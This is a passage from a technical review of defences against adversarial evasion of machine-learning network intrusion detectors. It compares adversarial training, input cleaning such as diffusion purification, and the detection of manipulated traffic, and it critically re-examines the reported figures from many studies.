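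The layer-wise method does better than the alternatives in every row, without reducing ordinary accuracy. But it classifies only 31% to 43% of altered flows correctly, while random guessing between two labels would score 50%. The detector is therefore not robust in any useful sense, at least at this budget. Its ordinary accuracy is also a concern. If errors are equally common on benign and malicious flows, 95% accuracy means a false-alarm rate of 5%, or 50,000 false alarms a day on the million-flow network.

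The figures under attack are doubtful because PGD did less damage than FGSM to both trained models, although it should normally do at least as much. This is probably because of PGD's settings. It started from a random point within the budget and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature at most 0.1 from that point. Even if every step goes in the same harmful direction, features end up on average only about 0.09 from their original values in that direction, while FGSM moves them the full 0.3. A PGD attack with larger steps would probably lower the scores. The training examples came from the same weak attack, so fixing it might also produce a better defence.

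The other problem is that training can lower the total loss by changing the layer weights, and the easiest way to lower a weighted penalty is to make its weight negative. The weights started at 1 and finished at about −19.3 and −19.1. A negative weight turns the penalty into a reward, so by the end this term rewarded greater sensitivity in the layers. The optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by roughly its learning rate at each step when the gradient keeps the same sign. At a learning rate of 0.001, about 20,600 steps take a weight from 1 to about −19.6, almost regardless of how vulnerable the layer is. The scores did fall during training, from about 0.16 to 0.12 in the first layer and from 0.17 to 0.11 in the second, presumably because of the other terms. Some combination of these terms seems to help, but the results don't support the idea that the model learned which layers to protect.

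Roshan (2026), in *A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks*, combined adversarial training with Gaussian data augmentation, which adds copies of the training flows with random noise on every feature. As *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks and defences, points out, augmentation doesn't depend on any particular attack, and drawing random numbers takes far less computation than crafting adversarial examples. Compared with no defence, the combination raised the detector's accuracy from 26.5% to 96.6% under FGSM and from 49.6% to 89.2% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

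These numbers look far better than those of Nasir and colleagues, but attack strength ranged only from 0.0001 to 0.0009. If both studies scale their features similarly, the largest FGSM budget was more than 300 times smaller than 0.3. If features are scaled from 0 to 1, though, even a change that small could double the length of a very short flow.

The damage done by such small changes is also surprising. Like Raj and colleagues' random forest, the detector may have been so brittle that almost any change would cause errors. Training with random noise could repair this brittleness without giving much protection against a determined attacker. In a linear model with 65 equal weights, independent noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ on each feature typically changes the score about an eighth as much as an attack that moves every feature by $\varepsilon$, because most of the random changes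 cancel out. Testing the undefended detector with noise alone would show how much of the improvement came from repairing this brittleness.

Roshan describes the attacks as making the detector mistake benign traffic for malicious, which is the opposite of evasion. Overall accuracy combines both errors, so a defender can't tell from it how many disguised attacks would get through.

### How far the protection extends

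*Defense-GAN* noted in 2018 that adversarial training works less well when the attacker uses a different method from the one used in training. Alatawi's results are consistent with this, since the retrained detectors still did badly against one query-based attack. But adversarial training can also protect against attacks the model hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues trained with methods related to FGSM and still weakened most of the query-based attacks.

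The attack budget is a firmer limit on robustness. *Defense That Attacks* reports tests on image models that were all adversarially trained with a budget of 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. One of them, the standard network ResNet50, classified 60.6% of unaltered images correctly. Under PGD its accuracy was 45.3% at a budget of 1, 31.5% at the training budget of 2, 13.2% at 4 and 8.2% at 5. Accuracy fell steadily below and above the training budget, with no sharp break at it. Showing that a detector is robust at a budget of 0.001 therefore gives very little evidence that it is robust at 0.01.

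If training with a larger budget allows changes that give malicious flows the same features as common benign ones, the model has to raise false alarms or miss attacks, as in the example with timing and volume. The sensible limit is the largest change that leaves the attack working, and that will differ between attacks. For example, a slow password-guessing attack can wait much longer between packets than a flood can. A single budget will be too large for some features and types of traffic and too small for others, which is another argument for rules like those PANTS uses.

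For detectors that read flow records, adversarial training takes a manageable amount of computation. Ten PGD steps require eleven gradient computations per update instead of one, but Nasir and colleagues' networks are small. A training pass through the data took 1.2 minutes for the undefended network, 2.8 minutes for the existing adversarially trained one and 3.3 minutes for their own. All three took 0.8 milliseconds to classify a flow. *Defense That Attacks* used free adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation because it goes through each batch several times and uses one backward pass to update both the parameters and the alterations. Using a solver adds computation, and Jin and Apostolaki found that matching every proposed feature could require too much of it, which is one reason they rank the features first. With any of these methods, the defender has to repeat the extra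 computation each time they retrain the detector on newer traffic.

### Should anyone publish a hardened model?

Adversarial training can also affect people who use other models. *Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, trained 36 image architectures adversarially and compared them with their ordinary versions. For the main transfer test, the researchers made adversarial examples on both versions of four smaller architectures and tried them on both versions of eight larger ones. They used 2,000 images and an attack chosen for how well it transfers between architectures. Lower accuracy on the larger models means more successful transfer.

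| Examples made on | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Examples made on hardened models reduced accuracy more for both kinds of target, and the difference was much greater for hardened targets. Hardened models were more accurate than ordinary ones against examples from ordinary surrogates (48% against 33%), but less accurate against examples from hardened surrogates. A defender who tested only with ordinary surrogates would have concluded that the hardened model was safer.

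The researchers attribute this to hardened models relying more on general features, such as the shape of an animal's head and legs, while ordinary models rely more on local texture. Different hardened models would then depend on the same features, so an alteration that disrupts those features would disrupt many of the models. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding that smoother surrogates produce more transferable attacks, because adversarial training generally makes a model smoother.

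The test was severe, because the attack's budget was 16, eight times the budget in training, and the ResNet50 figures show that little protection remains even at 5. Hardened targets might have resisted the attack much better at a budget of 2. The hardened models also misclassified between 28% and 50% of unaltered images, so some of the errors in the right-hand column would have happened without the attack. Those errors can't explain the gap between the two rows, because the targets were the same in both.

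It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to intrusion detectors. A row of packet timings has no equivalent of an animal's head, but two hardened detectors might well come to depend on the same few columns that are hard to alter. An attack on those columns would be harder to carry out but would probably transfer well. Zhang and colleagues' detectors could be used to test this directly, by crafting attacks against one retrained version and trying them on the others.

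For now it seems sensible to assume that publishing a hardened detector will help attackers somewhat, mainly against other hardened detectors that use similar features and data. Keeping it private would often achieve little, because attackers could train a similar one themselves. At 3.3 minutes per pass, anyone with a public dataset could train a model like Nasir and colleagues' in a little over an hour. Other researchers also need access to research models trained on public data to check claims of robustness. A detector trained on a company's own traffic is different, because an outsider can't easily reproduce the data. Its owner has a good reason to publish the training method and test results but not the parameters. A vendor who ships one hardened model to many customers should test each new version against adversarial examples made on the previous one.

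## Can an input be cleaned before it is classified?

Adversarial training changes the detector, so a defender has to repeat it for every new model. Input preprocessing leaves the detector alone and changes each flow on its way in. With $g$ for the cleaning step and $f$ for the detector, the system computes $f(g(x))$ in place of $f(x)$, and the defender wants

$$g(x+\delta)\approx g(x)\ \text{ for every } \delta\in S, \qquad f(g(x)) = f(x)\ \text{ on ordinary traffic.}$$

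The first condition doesn't involve $f$, so one cleaning step might protect any detector placed after it. But the two conditions conflict. A step that turned every flow into the same row would fully satisfy the first, and the detector could no longer tell one flow from another.

### Removing columns

The simplest cleaning step is to delete the columns that an attacker can easily change. The step itself needs no training, but the designer has to retrain the detector on the remaining columns. Changing a deleted column then has no effect on any model, which is a firmer guarantee than the other methods offer.

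*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) sorts flow features by who controls them. Attackers directly control their own packet counts, byte counts, durations and flags. They can influence statistics that cover several flows by repeating their behaviour, but they can't change features that the remote host or the network determines.

The choice of input features can matter more than the choice of model. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) examines the easiest single change an attacker can make to a phishing page. If that change gets most detected pages past a classifier, the effort it takes sets an upper limit on the classifier's robustness. This held for every architecture in the study, so switching models could not raise the limit, but removing or hardening the easily changed features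 could.

Removing the columns that attackers control can weaken a detector, because those columns often help it recognise attacks. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measured this effect on botnet flows. Random forests using 20 columns caught 97% of the malicious flows, but only 26% after small increases in duration, packets and bytes. Retraining without the four altered columns reduced detection of unaltered attacks to 90% and precision from 97.7% to 85.0%, which implies roughly seven times as many false alarms on the same traffic. The researchers didn't attack the reduced forests, which may still have been vulnerable. The original 20 columns also included total bytes, bytes per second and packets per second, all of which change when an attacker pads or delays packets.

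The losses can be much larger. *NetGuise* (2026) restricted the inputs of a classifier that labels traffic from the first packets of each flow. The classifier's macro-F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate, averaged over the classes, fell from 97.2% to 62.1% with only packet directions and timing, and to 41.5% with directions alone.

*Methods for Improving Robustness against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (McCarthy, 2023) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy on an easier task. A neural network using 76 columns separated flooding traffic in CIC-IDS2017 from benign traffic almost perfectly, but FGSM reduced its accuracy to 58.6%. McCarthy repeatedly removed the column that FGSM had changed most, retrained the network and attacked it again. This raised accuracy under attack to 78.6% without reducing accuracy on unaltered flows. Larger attack budgets required removing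 more columns. A model with about 50 columns withstood a budget of 0.05, and one with about 20 withstood 0.10, but 20 columns were still too many at 0.15.

Standard FGSM moves every column by the same amount unless the column reaches the end of its range or doesn't affect the loss, so the size of the change in those results may not reliably show which columns are weak. McCarthy also tried a set of 20 columns ranked by importance, but accuracy on unaltered inputs was only about 85%, and the set still included the source port, which an attacker can choose freely.

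*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) provides better evidence, because its attack changed real packets and the researchers replayed the traffic to check that it was still harmful. They removed the least robust 20% of the features from Kitsune, a detector made of many small autoencoders. This reduced evasion more than adversarial training did, and more than ordinary feature selection that removed the same number of features. F1 changed by no more than 5%.

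Careful feature selection has also helped in malware detection. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), attacks got every malicious file past a nearest-neighbour classifier that used a large standard feature set, but changed only 6.5% of its decisions when it used hand-picked features. However, detection was worse with the smaller set. Zhang, Han and colleagues found that fragile columns carry useful information, so deleting them makes detection worse unless the remaining columns carry the same information.

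### Rounding

Rounding keeps every column but reduces the number of values each can take. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed this for images, arguing that inputs have far more possible values than a classifier needs and that the excess gives attackers more ways to construct adversarial inputs. Rounding requires choosing a step size but no training.

Rounding each feature to the nearest 0.1 removes an attacker's shift from 0.52 to 0.49, because both values become 0.5. But it enlarges a shift of the same size from 0.56 to 0.53. Those values become 0.6 and 0.5, so the detector's input changes by 0.1, more than three times the attacker's change.

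Suppose the step is $q$, the shift is $s$ (smaller than $q$), and the original values are spread evenly. The shift crosses a rounding threshold with probability $s/q$, and when it does, it becomes a change of $q$. The average change is therefore

$$\frac{s}{q}\times q = s,$$

exactly what it would be without rounding. In the example, rounding hides 70% of the shifts and enlarges the other 30%. An attacker who knows the step size can do better by leaving the hidden ones alone and moving the others just past a threshold. A value of 0.56 only has to fall below 0.55.

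Values in real flow records are spread very unevenly. If the longest flow in a dataset lasts 120 seconds, a rounding step of 0.1 is 12 seconds, and every flow shorter than 6 seconds gets a duration of zero. This removes most small changes to short flows, but also the difference between a tenth of a second and five seconds. Taking logarithms first would preserve more of that difference, but it would also let the attacker cross more rounding thresholds.

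*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) recounts that squeezing alone stopped between 84% and 100% of adversarial examples in the original tests on images, where the attacks took no account of the defence. The paper then introduces an adaptive attack and reports that squeezing was not effective against it.

Saving traffic as packets works much like rounding, because packets hold whole numbers of bytes and capture files record time with limited precision. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that writing adversarial examples to a packet file and measuring them again weakened or erased the alterations. This step hampers feature-space attacks but gives little protection against realisable ones.

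### Rebuilding the flow with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, usually after squeezing it through a narrow layer. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged copy $\tilde x$, with noise added or some values hidden, and learns to output the original flow:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|G_\phi(\tilde x)-x\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $G_\phi$ is the autoencoder and $\phi$ its parameters. Training requires unaltered flows but no labels, adversarial examples or classifier. An adversarial flow should lie slightly outside the patterns that ordinary flows follow, and an autoencoder that has learned those patterns should bring it back to them. *OTAD* (2024) states that such methods can defend against unseen attacks because they are separate from the classifier and the attack, but warns that small datasets may not be enough to train a good generative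 model.

An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic would tend to rebuild malicious flows as benign ones, which would help attacks evade the classifier. A cleaner placed in front of a classifier therefore has to be trained on malicious traffic too, including rare attacks such as SQL injection. Imperfect cleaning can also leave part of the adversarial change in place, and *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) notes that later layers of an image classifier can amplify what is left.

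Some designs combine cleaning steps. *Development of an Adapter for Analyzing and Protecting Machine Learning Models* (2025) removes timestamps, addresses and ports from the traffic of internet-connected devices, then passes the remaining features through a six-layer autoencoder before classification.

In *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Hashemi and Keller (2020) used a denoising autoencoder as the detector itself rather than as a cleaner in front of one, so they trained it only on benign traffic. It hides 75% of the input values at random, reconstructs the whole input and measures the error. Malicious traffic should produce larger errors because the training data contained none. A single random mask might hide the values that matter most, so the full version tries 100 masks, divides the scores into five groups and adds up the lowest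 score from each.

The detector was trained on the benign Monday traffic in CIC-IDS2017 and tested on the rest of the week. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the version that reads flows caught 25.5% of unaltered attacks, averaged across attack types, and the version that reads packets caught 34.8%. Both did better than the earlier detectors in the comparison but still missed most attacks.

For the adversarial test, Hashemi and Keller gave the attacker a full copy of the detector. They raised the false-alarm rate to 10% because the older detectors caught too little at 1% for a useful comparison. The attacker could delay or split packets and inject fake ones when attacking the packet version. The packet version caught 62.1% of adversarial traffic, 2.4 percentage points less than before the attacker altered it, while Kitsune's detection rate fell by 26.7 points to 16.6%. The flow version caught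 47.0%, compared with about 35% for each of two older detectors.

These are good results against an informed attacker, but a 10% false-alarm rate would overwhelm the staff of a busy network. Some of the resistance comes from chance, because the deployed detector and the attacker's copy draw different masks. An attacker could reduce that advantage by keeping only examples that evade detection under many different masks.

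Speed is less of a problem. On one Nvidia Titan V graphics processor, the detector handled 17,550 flows a second, while a million flows a day averages about 12 a second. The packet version handled 65,700 packets a second when it examined them in separate groups of 20. If packets average 500 bytes, that is about 260 megabits a second, so a full one-gigabit link would need four such processors.

### Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

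A diffusion model learns to undo random noise in many small steps. To purify a flow, the defender adds noise for $t$ steps and then runs the model for $t$ steps to remove it. A single formula gives the result of the first half:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z, \qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i),$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\beta_i$ sets how much of it step $i$ adds. The second half requires a neural network, which runs once per step. The noise should drown the alteration, and the network should then rebuild a realistic flow. As with the autoencoder, training requires only unaltered traffic.

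In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to clean inputs from the UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD datasets before classifying them. The detector was a neural network with five hidden layers, and the diffusion network had ten hidden layers of 960 units. An FGSM attack with a perturbation budget of 0.03 reduced the detector's accuracy from 86% to 2%. Adding noise to the inputs over 44 steps and reconstructing them over another 44 raised accuracy on the adversarial examples to 78%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary flows to 80%.

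More noise removes more of the alteration, but also more of the information that separates malicious flows from benign ones. After about 90 steps, the detector did almost equally well on adversarial and ordinary flows, but its accuracy on both was falling. Beyond 600 steps, the rebuilt flows were too noisy to classify. By Goodfellow's break-even formula, losing 6 points on ordinary inputs to gain 76 on adversarial ones raises overall accuracy only when more than 7.3% of inputs are adversarial. If the detector's error rate is the same for malicious and benign flows, the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs from 86% to 80% also adds 60,000 false alarms a day on the million-flow network.

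The method worked against all five attacks they tried. The table gives the best accuracy after purification for each.

| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| Repeated small FGSM steps | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| DeepFool | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| JSMA | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.9% | 75.8% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because each uses the number of steps that worked best against that attack. On UNSW-NB15, the best number was 17 for Carlini-Wagner and about 46 for FGSM, but a defender has to choose one number without knowing which attack will come. The figures also don't measure how many disguised attacks the detector caught. Accuracy can fall to 2% only if the attack alters benign flows as well as malicious ones, so part of the recovered accuracy comes from benign flows that the attack had made look malicious.

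The results of Merzouk and colleagues indicate that larger alterations need more noise and are harder to clean. On UNSW-NB15, the best accuracy under FGSM fell from 79.8% at an attack budget of 0.01 to 76.3% at 0.05. They also conclude that the best noise variance is close to the attack budget, but the evidence for this is weak. With a budget of 0.03, the best variance ranged from 0.012 to 0.036. Their most accurate setting on UNSW-NB15 reached 81% after 43 steps that each added 0.0001, a total of only 0.0043. Any match with the budget would also disappear if the features were on a different scale, because variance depends on the square of a feature's scale.

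The paper gives no processing times, but the layer sizes allow an estimate. The diffusion network performs about 8.3 million multiplications per step between its hidden layers, compared with 1.3 million for the detector to classify a flow. Forty-four steps therefore require about 280 times as much computation as classification. A graphics processor sustaining ten trillion operations a second could clean roughly 14,000 flows a second, which is plenty for the million-flow network but possibly not for a large provider.

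Diffusion purification may be possible with fewer steps, depending on how the reverse process is run. For images, *ADBM* (2024) found that with one method, a single step gave 41.4% accuracy under attack and 100 steps gave 41.2%. With another, a single step reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 17.6%. Diffusion purification has been little tested on network traffic, and the survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still calls purification a potential direction for intrusion detection.

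### Is cleaning independent of the model?

A designer can train a cleaner without the classifier, but its protection still depends on the classifier and the attack. Merzouk and colleagues made their adversarial examples using the detector alone, without accounting for the purifier. An attacker who expects a purifier can treat it and the classifier as a single model, $f(g(x))$, build a surrogate with its own cleaning step, and look for alterations that still work after cleaning. *OTAD* acknowledges that attackers can construct such examples using the gradients of the cleaning process.

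Image purifiers have done much worse under attacks of this kind. The original evaluation of DiffPure, an early diffusion purifier, reported 70.6% accuracy under attack on a standard image dataset. A later evaluation using the full gradients found about 46.8%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). In *TARO* (2026), an attack designed for diffusion purifiers reduced accuracy to 0.0% with two standard purifiers, although newer methods held up better. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these purifiers resist attacks mainly because their randomness makes good attack directions hard to find, and that they are poor at removing the alteration.

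Stronger cleaning can improve accuracy under attack but reduce it on unaltered inputs. With *PurSAMERE* (2026), another image purifier, increasing the cleaning strength raised accuracy under an attack on the purifier from 48.2% to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.2% to 85.7%.

Attacking a purifier can also take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reduced the average accuracy of a diffusion-based defence for images to 28.1%, but the attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors. Flow records are much smaller than images, and Merzouk and colleagues' purifier is much smaller than the image purifier, so defenders of networks shouldn't count on attacks needing as much computation.

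The attacker may not need the defender's purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, kept an image classifier fixed and changed only the cleaning step in front of it. They made adversarial examples through one diffusion purifier and tried them on eight other cleaning methods, including simple filters, JPEG compression and other diffusion purifiers. With a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker's choice of purifier still matters, because examples made through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers.

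This is strong evidence that attacks on cleaning steps transfer, at least for images. But Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the target's classifier, so their result doesn't show how well an attack would work if the classifier differed too.

There is much less evidence from network traffic. McCarthy generated new attacks against each reduced model, though only with FGSM, and Hashemi and Keller attacked a full copy of their detector. Neither used a separate cleaner that could be moved to another classifier. Ennaji and colleagues observed in 2024 that intrusion detection research had only partially addressed adaptive attacks.

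The claim that a cleaner works with any classifier also needs testing on ordinary traffic. Merzouk and colleagues used only neural network detectors. A random forest might misclassify unattacked flows after cleaning, because changing a zero to 0.02 can change a tree's output. Retraining the forest on cleaned flows would probably help, but then a defender could no longer simply place the cleaner in front of an existing detector.

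A better test would use two pairs of models, each made up of a cleaner and a classifier, and train each pair on a separate half of the traffic. Researchers could make adversarial examples using one pair and try them on the other, then repeat the test without the cleaners to see how much protection the cleaners add.

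## Can manipulated traffic be recognised and rejected?

Preprocessing tries to undo an alteration. A defender can instead leave the flow as it is and look for signs of tampering. A second detector gives each flow a suspicion score $s(x)$, and the system rejects any flow that scores above a threshold $\tau$. An altered flow then gets through only if

$$f(x+\delta)=\text{benign} \quad\text{and}\quad s(x+\delta)\le\tau .$$

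Adding a second detector that looks for manipulated traffic means an attacker has to evade two detectors instead of one, but it can also add false alarms. If the intrusion detector flags 0.6% of benign flows and the second detector flags 1%, together they can flag up to 1.6%.

### What a second detector can measure

One signal of manipulation is a flow's distance from the training data. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the flow lies from the average, allowing for columns that normally rise and fall together. Suppose packet count and byte count have a correlation of 0.9. A flow one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.0, but if its byte count is instead one standard deviation below average, the distance is 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

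One weakness of scoring traffic by its distance from benign traffic is that a good disguise may lower the score. Unaltered attacks often lie far from benign traffic already, and disguising one moves it closer.

Disagreement among models is another possible sign of manipulation, because an alteration crafted against one model may mislead only some of the others. If three of six models give a flow a 90% chance of being benign and the other three give it 10%, the flow is suspicious. However, the examples that transfer best mislead all six models and so produce no disagreement.

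A model's uncertainty can also reveal an attack. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. With two labels, it is 0.68 when the model is 57% sure and 0.06 when it is 99% sure. Many attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where entropy is high, but an attacker can lower the entropy by moving the input further past the boundary. Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run the network several times with random units switched off and measure how much the answers vary. *NetDiffuser* (2026) describes a detector from image recognition that combines this second estimate with a measure of how common similar inputs are.

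The simplest sign of manipulation is inconsistent features, such as a byte rate that doesn't match the byte count and duration. A program can check for this without training. But features computed from real packets always agree with each other, so this check stops only feature-space attacks, which edit the features directly. The experiments below all use such attacks, so a trained detector may have learned to spot rows that no attacker could send.

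All of these signals come from a single flow. Query detection relies on similarity among successive flows, so it needs a record of what each sender has sent before.

*MANDA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an early design for intrusion detectors, combines two signals to detect manipulated traffic. It checks whether the model's label agrees with where the flow lies relative to known traffic, because a disguised attack may still resemble other attacks even when the model labels it benign. It also checks whether the flow is close to the decision boundary, because a disguised attack may have only just crossed it.

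### Detect and Reject

Debicha, Debatty and colleagues (2021), in *Detect & Reject for Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested rejection against transferred attacks. They split the NSL-KDD training data into two halves of about 50,400 flows each. They trained the surrogate, a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units, on one half and five target models on the other: a support vector machine, a decision tree, a logistic regression, a random forest and a linear discriminant analysis.

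They then altered the test flows with FGSM and PGD to fool the surrogate, and tested the five targets on the altered flows. All five lost accuracy, though less than the surrogate did, and the tree and the forest lost the least. In *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (2023), a thesis that repeats the experiment, a network of the same design as the surrogate fell from 99.61% accuracy to 14.13% under FGSM and 8.85% under PGD.

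As a defence, the researchers retrained each target with a third label, "adversarial", alongside normal and abnormal. They used PGD to generate the examples for this label, and the system rejected any flow that received it. All five targets became more robust to both attacks, and the tree and the forest recognised more adversarial flows than the other three.

This is encouraging, because the surrogate and the targets differed in both design and training data. But the results are shown only as accuracy curves, without a false-alarm rate. The attacks also altered every test flow, including the 53% that were benign. Accuracy therefore mixes disguised attacks that the system caught with harmless flows that an attacker would have no reason to disguise.

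The source of the training examples also matters, and Debicha and colleagues don't say which model they attacked with PGD to produce them. It can't have been the tree or the forest, which have no gradient. If it was the surrogate, the defender trained on examples from the attacker's own model, which a real defender could not do. The largest changes should also be easy to recognise, because the attack strength went up to 1, which is either a full standard deviation or a column's whole range, depending on how they scaled the data.

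Giving adversarial traffic its own label is close to ordinary adversarial training. In both, the model learns from altered flows and raises an alarm when it recognises a malicious flow. With the extra label, staff also learn that someone may be trying to evade the detector. Finding out whether the label also helps catch more attacks would require a comparison with ordinary adversarial training at the same false-alarm rate. Alatawi also uses a separate label for adversarial traffic, in a system that combines several models.

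### A weighted suspicion score

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, combine three of the signals above. Six models classify each flow: a decision tree, a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees, a logistic regression and a perceptron. From their outputs and the flow itself, the system computes

$$s(x) = \alpha\,\hat H(x) + \beta\,\hat D(x) + \gamma\,\hat A(x), \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1 .$$

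$\hat H$ is the entropy of the combined prediction, $\hat D$ is the variance among the six models' probabilities, and $\hat A$ is the Mahalanobis distance from benign training traffic. Each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The weights depend on the kind of attack. If $\hat A$ is above 0.5, the system treats the attack as a "distribution shift", which adds random noise or a constant offset to every column, and uses the weights 0.44, 0.19 and 0.37. Otherwise it treats the attack as a gradient attack and uses 0.29, 0.45 and 0.25, with the most weight on disagreement. Olukola and Rahimi learned these weights from examples of six attacks on flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

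They report an average area under the curve of 94.2% over seven attacks. This is the probability that a randomly chosen altered flow scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%. Single signals did badly, with areas between 13.8% and 54.9%. An area well below 50% means that altered flows tended to look less suspicious than unaltered ones, as we would expect if the alterations make a flow more like benign traffic.

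The system performed much worse when its suspicion scores were turned into decisions. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold to give 10% false alarms on validation data, then ran three standard attacks and two adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks were designed with full knowledge of the system to keep its suspicion score low.

| Attack | Accuracy of the six models with a plain vote | Accuracy of AMDS | Altered flows flagged by the score |
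|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD | 95.5% | 93.4% | 1.8% |
| PGD, limiting the overall change | 83.4% | 80.5% | 14.0% |
| Adaptive, random search | 97.9% | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive, starting from FGSM | 95.8% | 94.4% | 3.1% |

A score that flagged flows at random would flag 10% of them at this threshold. This one flagged about 2% of the FGSM and PGD examples. That is hard to reconcile with the reported area of 94.3% for FGSM. If only 2.4% of altered flows score above a threshold that 10% of unaltered flows exceed, the area can be at most

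$$0.1\times 0.024 + 0.9\times 1 \approx 0.902 .$$

A shortcut in the system may explain the gap. When the six models together are more than 85% confident and their disagreement is below 0.15, AMDS accepts their label without computing a score. About three quarters of the test flows took this shortcut. Under the published formula, disagreement can't reach 0.15. Even if each of the six models were certain of a different label, averaging the variance over the seven labels would give only 0.12. Unless the limit applies to a rescaled value, confidence alone decides which flows skip the check. A transferred example that makes the models confidently wrong would therefore never receive a score.

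The main result against adaptive attacks is a success rate of 4.2% for the stronger one and 2.1% for the weaker. These are exactly the error rates of the plain vote under the same attacks (100% minus 95.8% and 97.9%). AMDS itself was wrong 5.6% and 3.9% of the time. The low success rates therefore show that the attacks were weak, since the six models' vote was rarely wrong even without any defence. Neither attack lowered the suspicion score at all. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the goals of keeping three signals low and causing a mistake may conflict. The search methods, one of them random, may also have been poor.

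AMDS did raise accuracy against random noise, from 54.5% to 83.8%, and slightly against constant offsets, from 49.1% to 55.2%. At least some of that gain comes from giving more weight to the models that cope best with such changes, not from rejecting flows. On UNSW-NB15 there was no gain (52.7%, compared with 52.9% for the plain vote). Olukola and Rahimi attribute this to the larger number of columns, which makes the same budget more damaging. But halving the budget left the plain vote at 51.5%, no better than before, so the strength of the attack is probably not the whole explanation.

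Adversarial training barely changed average accuracy over the seven attacks in their comparison (80.3% with it, 80.9% without). This is weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because the undefended models already classified about 96% of FGSM and PGD examples correctly, which left little room to improve on the attacks most like those in training. The large drops in accuracy came from noise and offsets, which the training did not include. Retraining helped Zhang and colleagues' detectors more, but those were much more vulnerable to begin with.

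The 10% threshold would be unusable if every flagged flow became an alarm. On the million-flow network, a score that caught every attack would flag 100 real attacks a day along with 100,000 false alarms, and one that caught 2.4% of attacks would flag only two or three. Keeping false alarms to 1,000 a day would require a threshold with a 0.1% false alarm rate, and the area under the curve barely measures performance there. For example, a score that caught no altered flows until the false alarm rate reached 5.8%, and all of them after that, would still have an area of 94.2%.

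### Attack methods absent from training

Olukola and Rahimi leave open how AMDS would perform against a family of attacks it had not learned from. Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022) tested this in *TAD*. Their intrusion detector consists of several small networks, each reading a different group of columns. They copied each small network, added two layers to the copy and trained it to tell altered flows from unaltered ones. They then combined the copies' answers using a rule that takes each copy's confidence into account.

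They trained these checks on one attack method at a time and tested them on four. Half the test flows were unaltered, so a check that flagged nothing would score 50%. The results for CIC-IDS2017 were:

| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 51.1% | 69.4% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 51.3% | 70.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 89.1% |
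| DeepFool | 99.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% | 98.0% |
| All four | 99.9% | 99.8% | 88.4% | 91.7% |

A check trained on FGSM recognised PGD perfectly, as expected, since PGD repeats the FGSM step. It was nearly useless against Carlini-Wagner, scoring 51.1%. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered flows, that score means it flagged altered flows at a rate only about two percentage points higher than unaltered ones.

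FGSM's uniform changes leave a more obvious pattern than Carlini-Wagner's minimal ones. Training a check on the subtlest attack available doesn't always prepare it for other attacks. The check trained on Carlini-Wagner did well on everything in the table, but on NSL-KDD the same training gave only 61.4% on FGSM and 54.3% on PGD. It is safer to assume that success on one method doesn't predict success on a different kind of method.

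For comparison, Debicha and colleagues flagged any flow on which an ordinary detector and an adversarially trained one disagreed. On CIC-IDS2017, this method scored lower on average than the dedicated check (74.1% against 88.7%), but higher in the hardest case, which was training on FGSM and testing on Carlini-Wagner (70.6% against 51.1%). On NSL-KDD, the two methods scored about the same in that case (52.6% against 51.0%).

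The attacker in these tests knew the intrusion detector but not the check. An attacker who expects a check can train their own alongside the surrogate and keep only examples that get past both. None of these studies measured how often such examples also get past the defender's check.

### Watching for repeated queries

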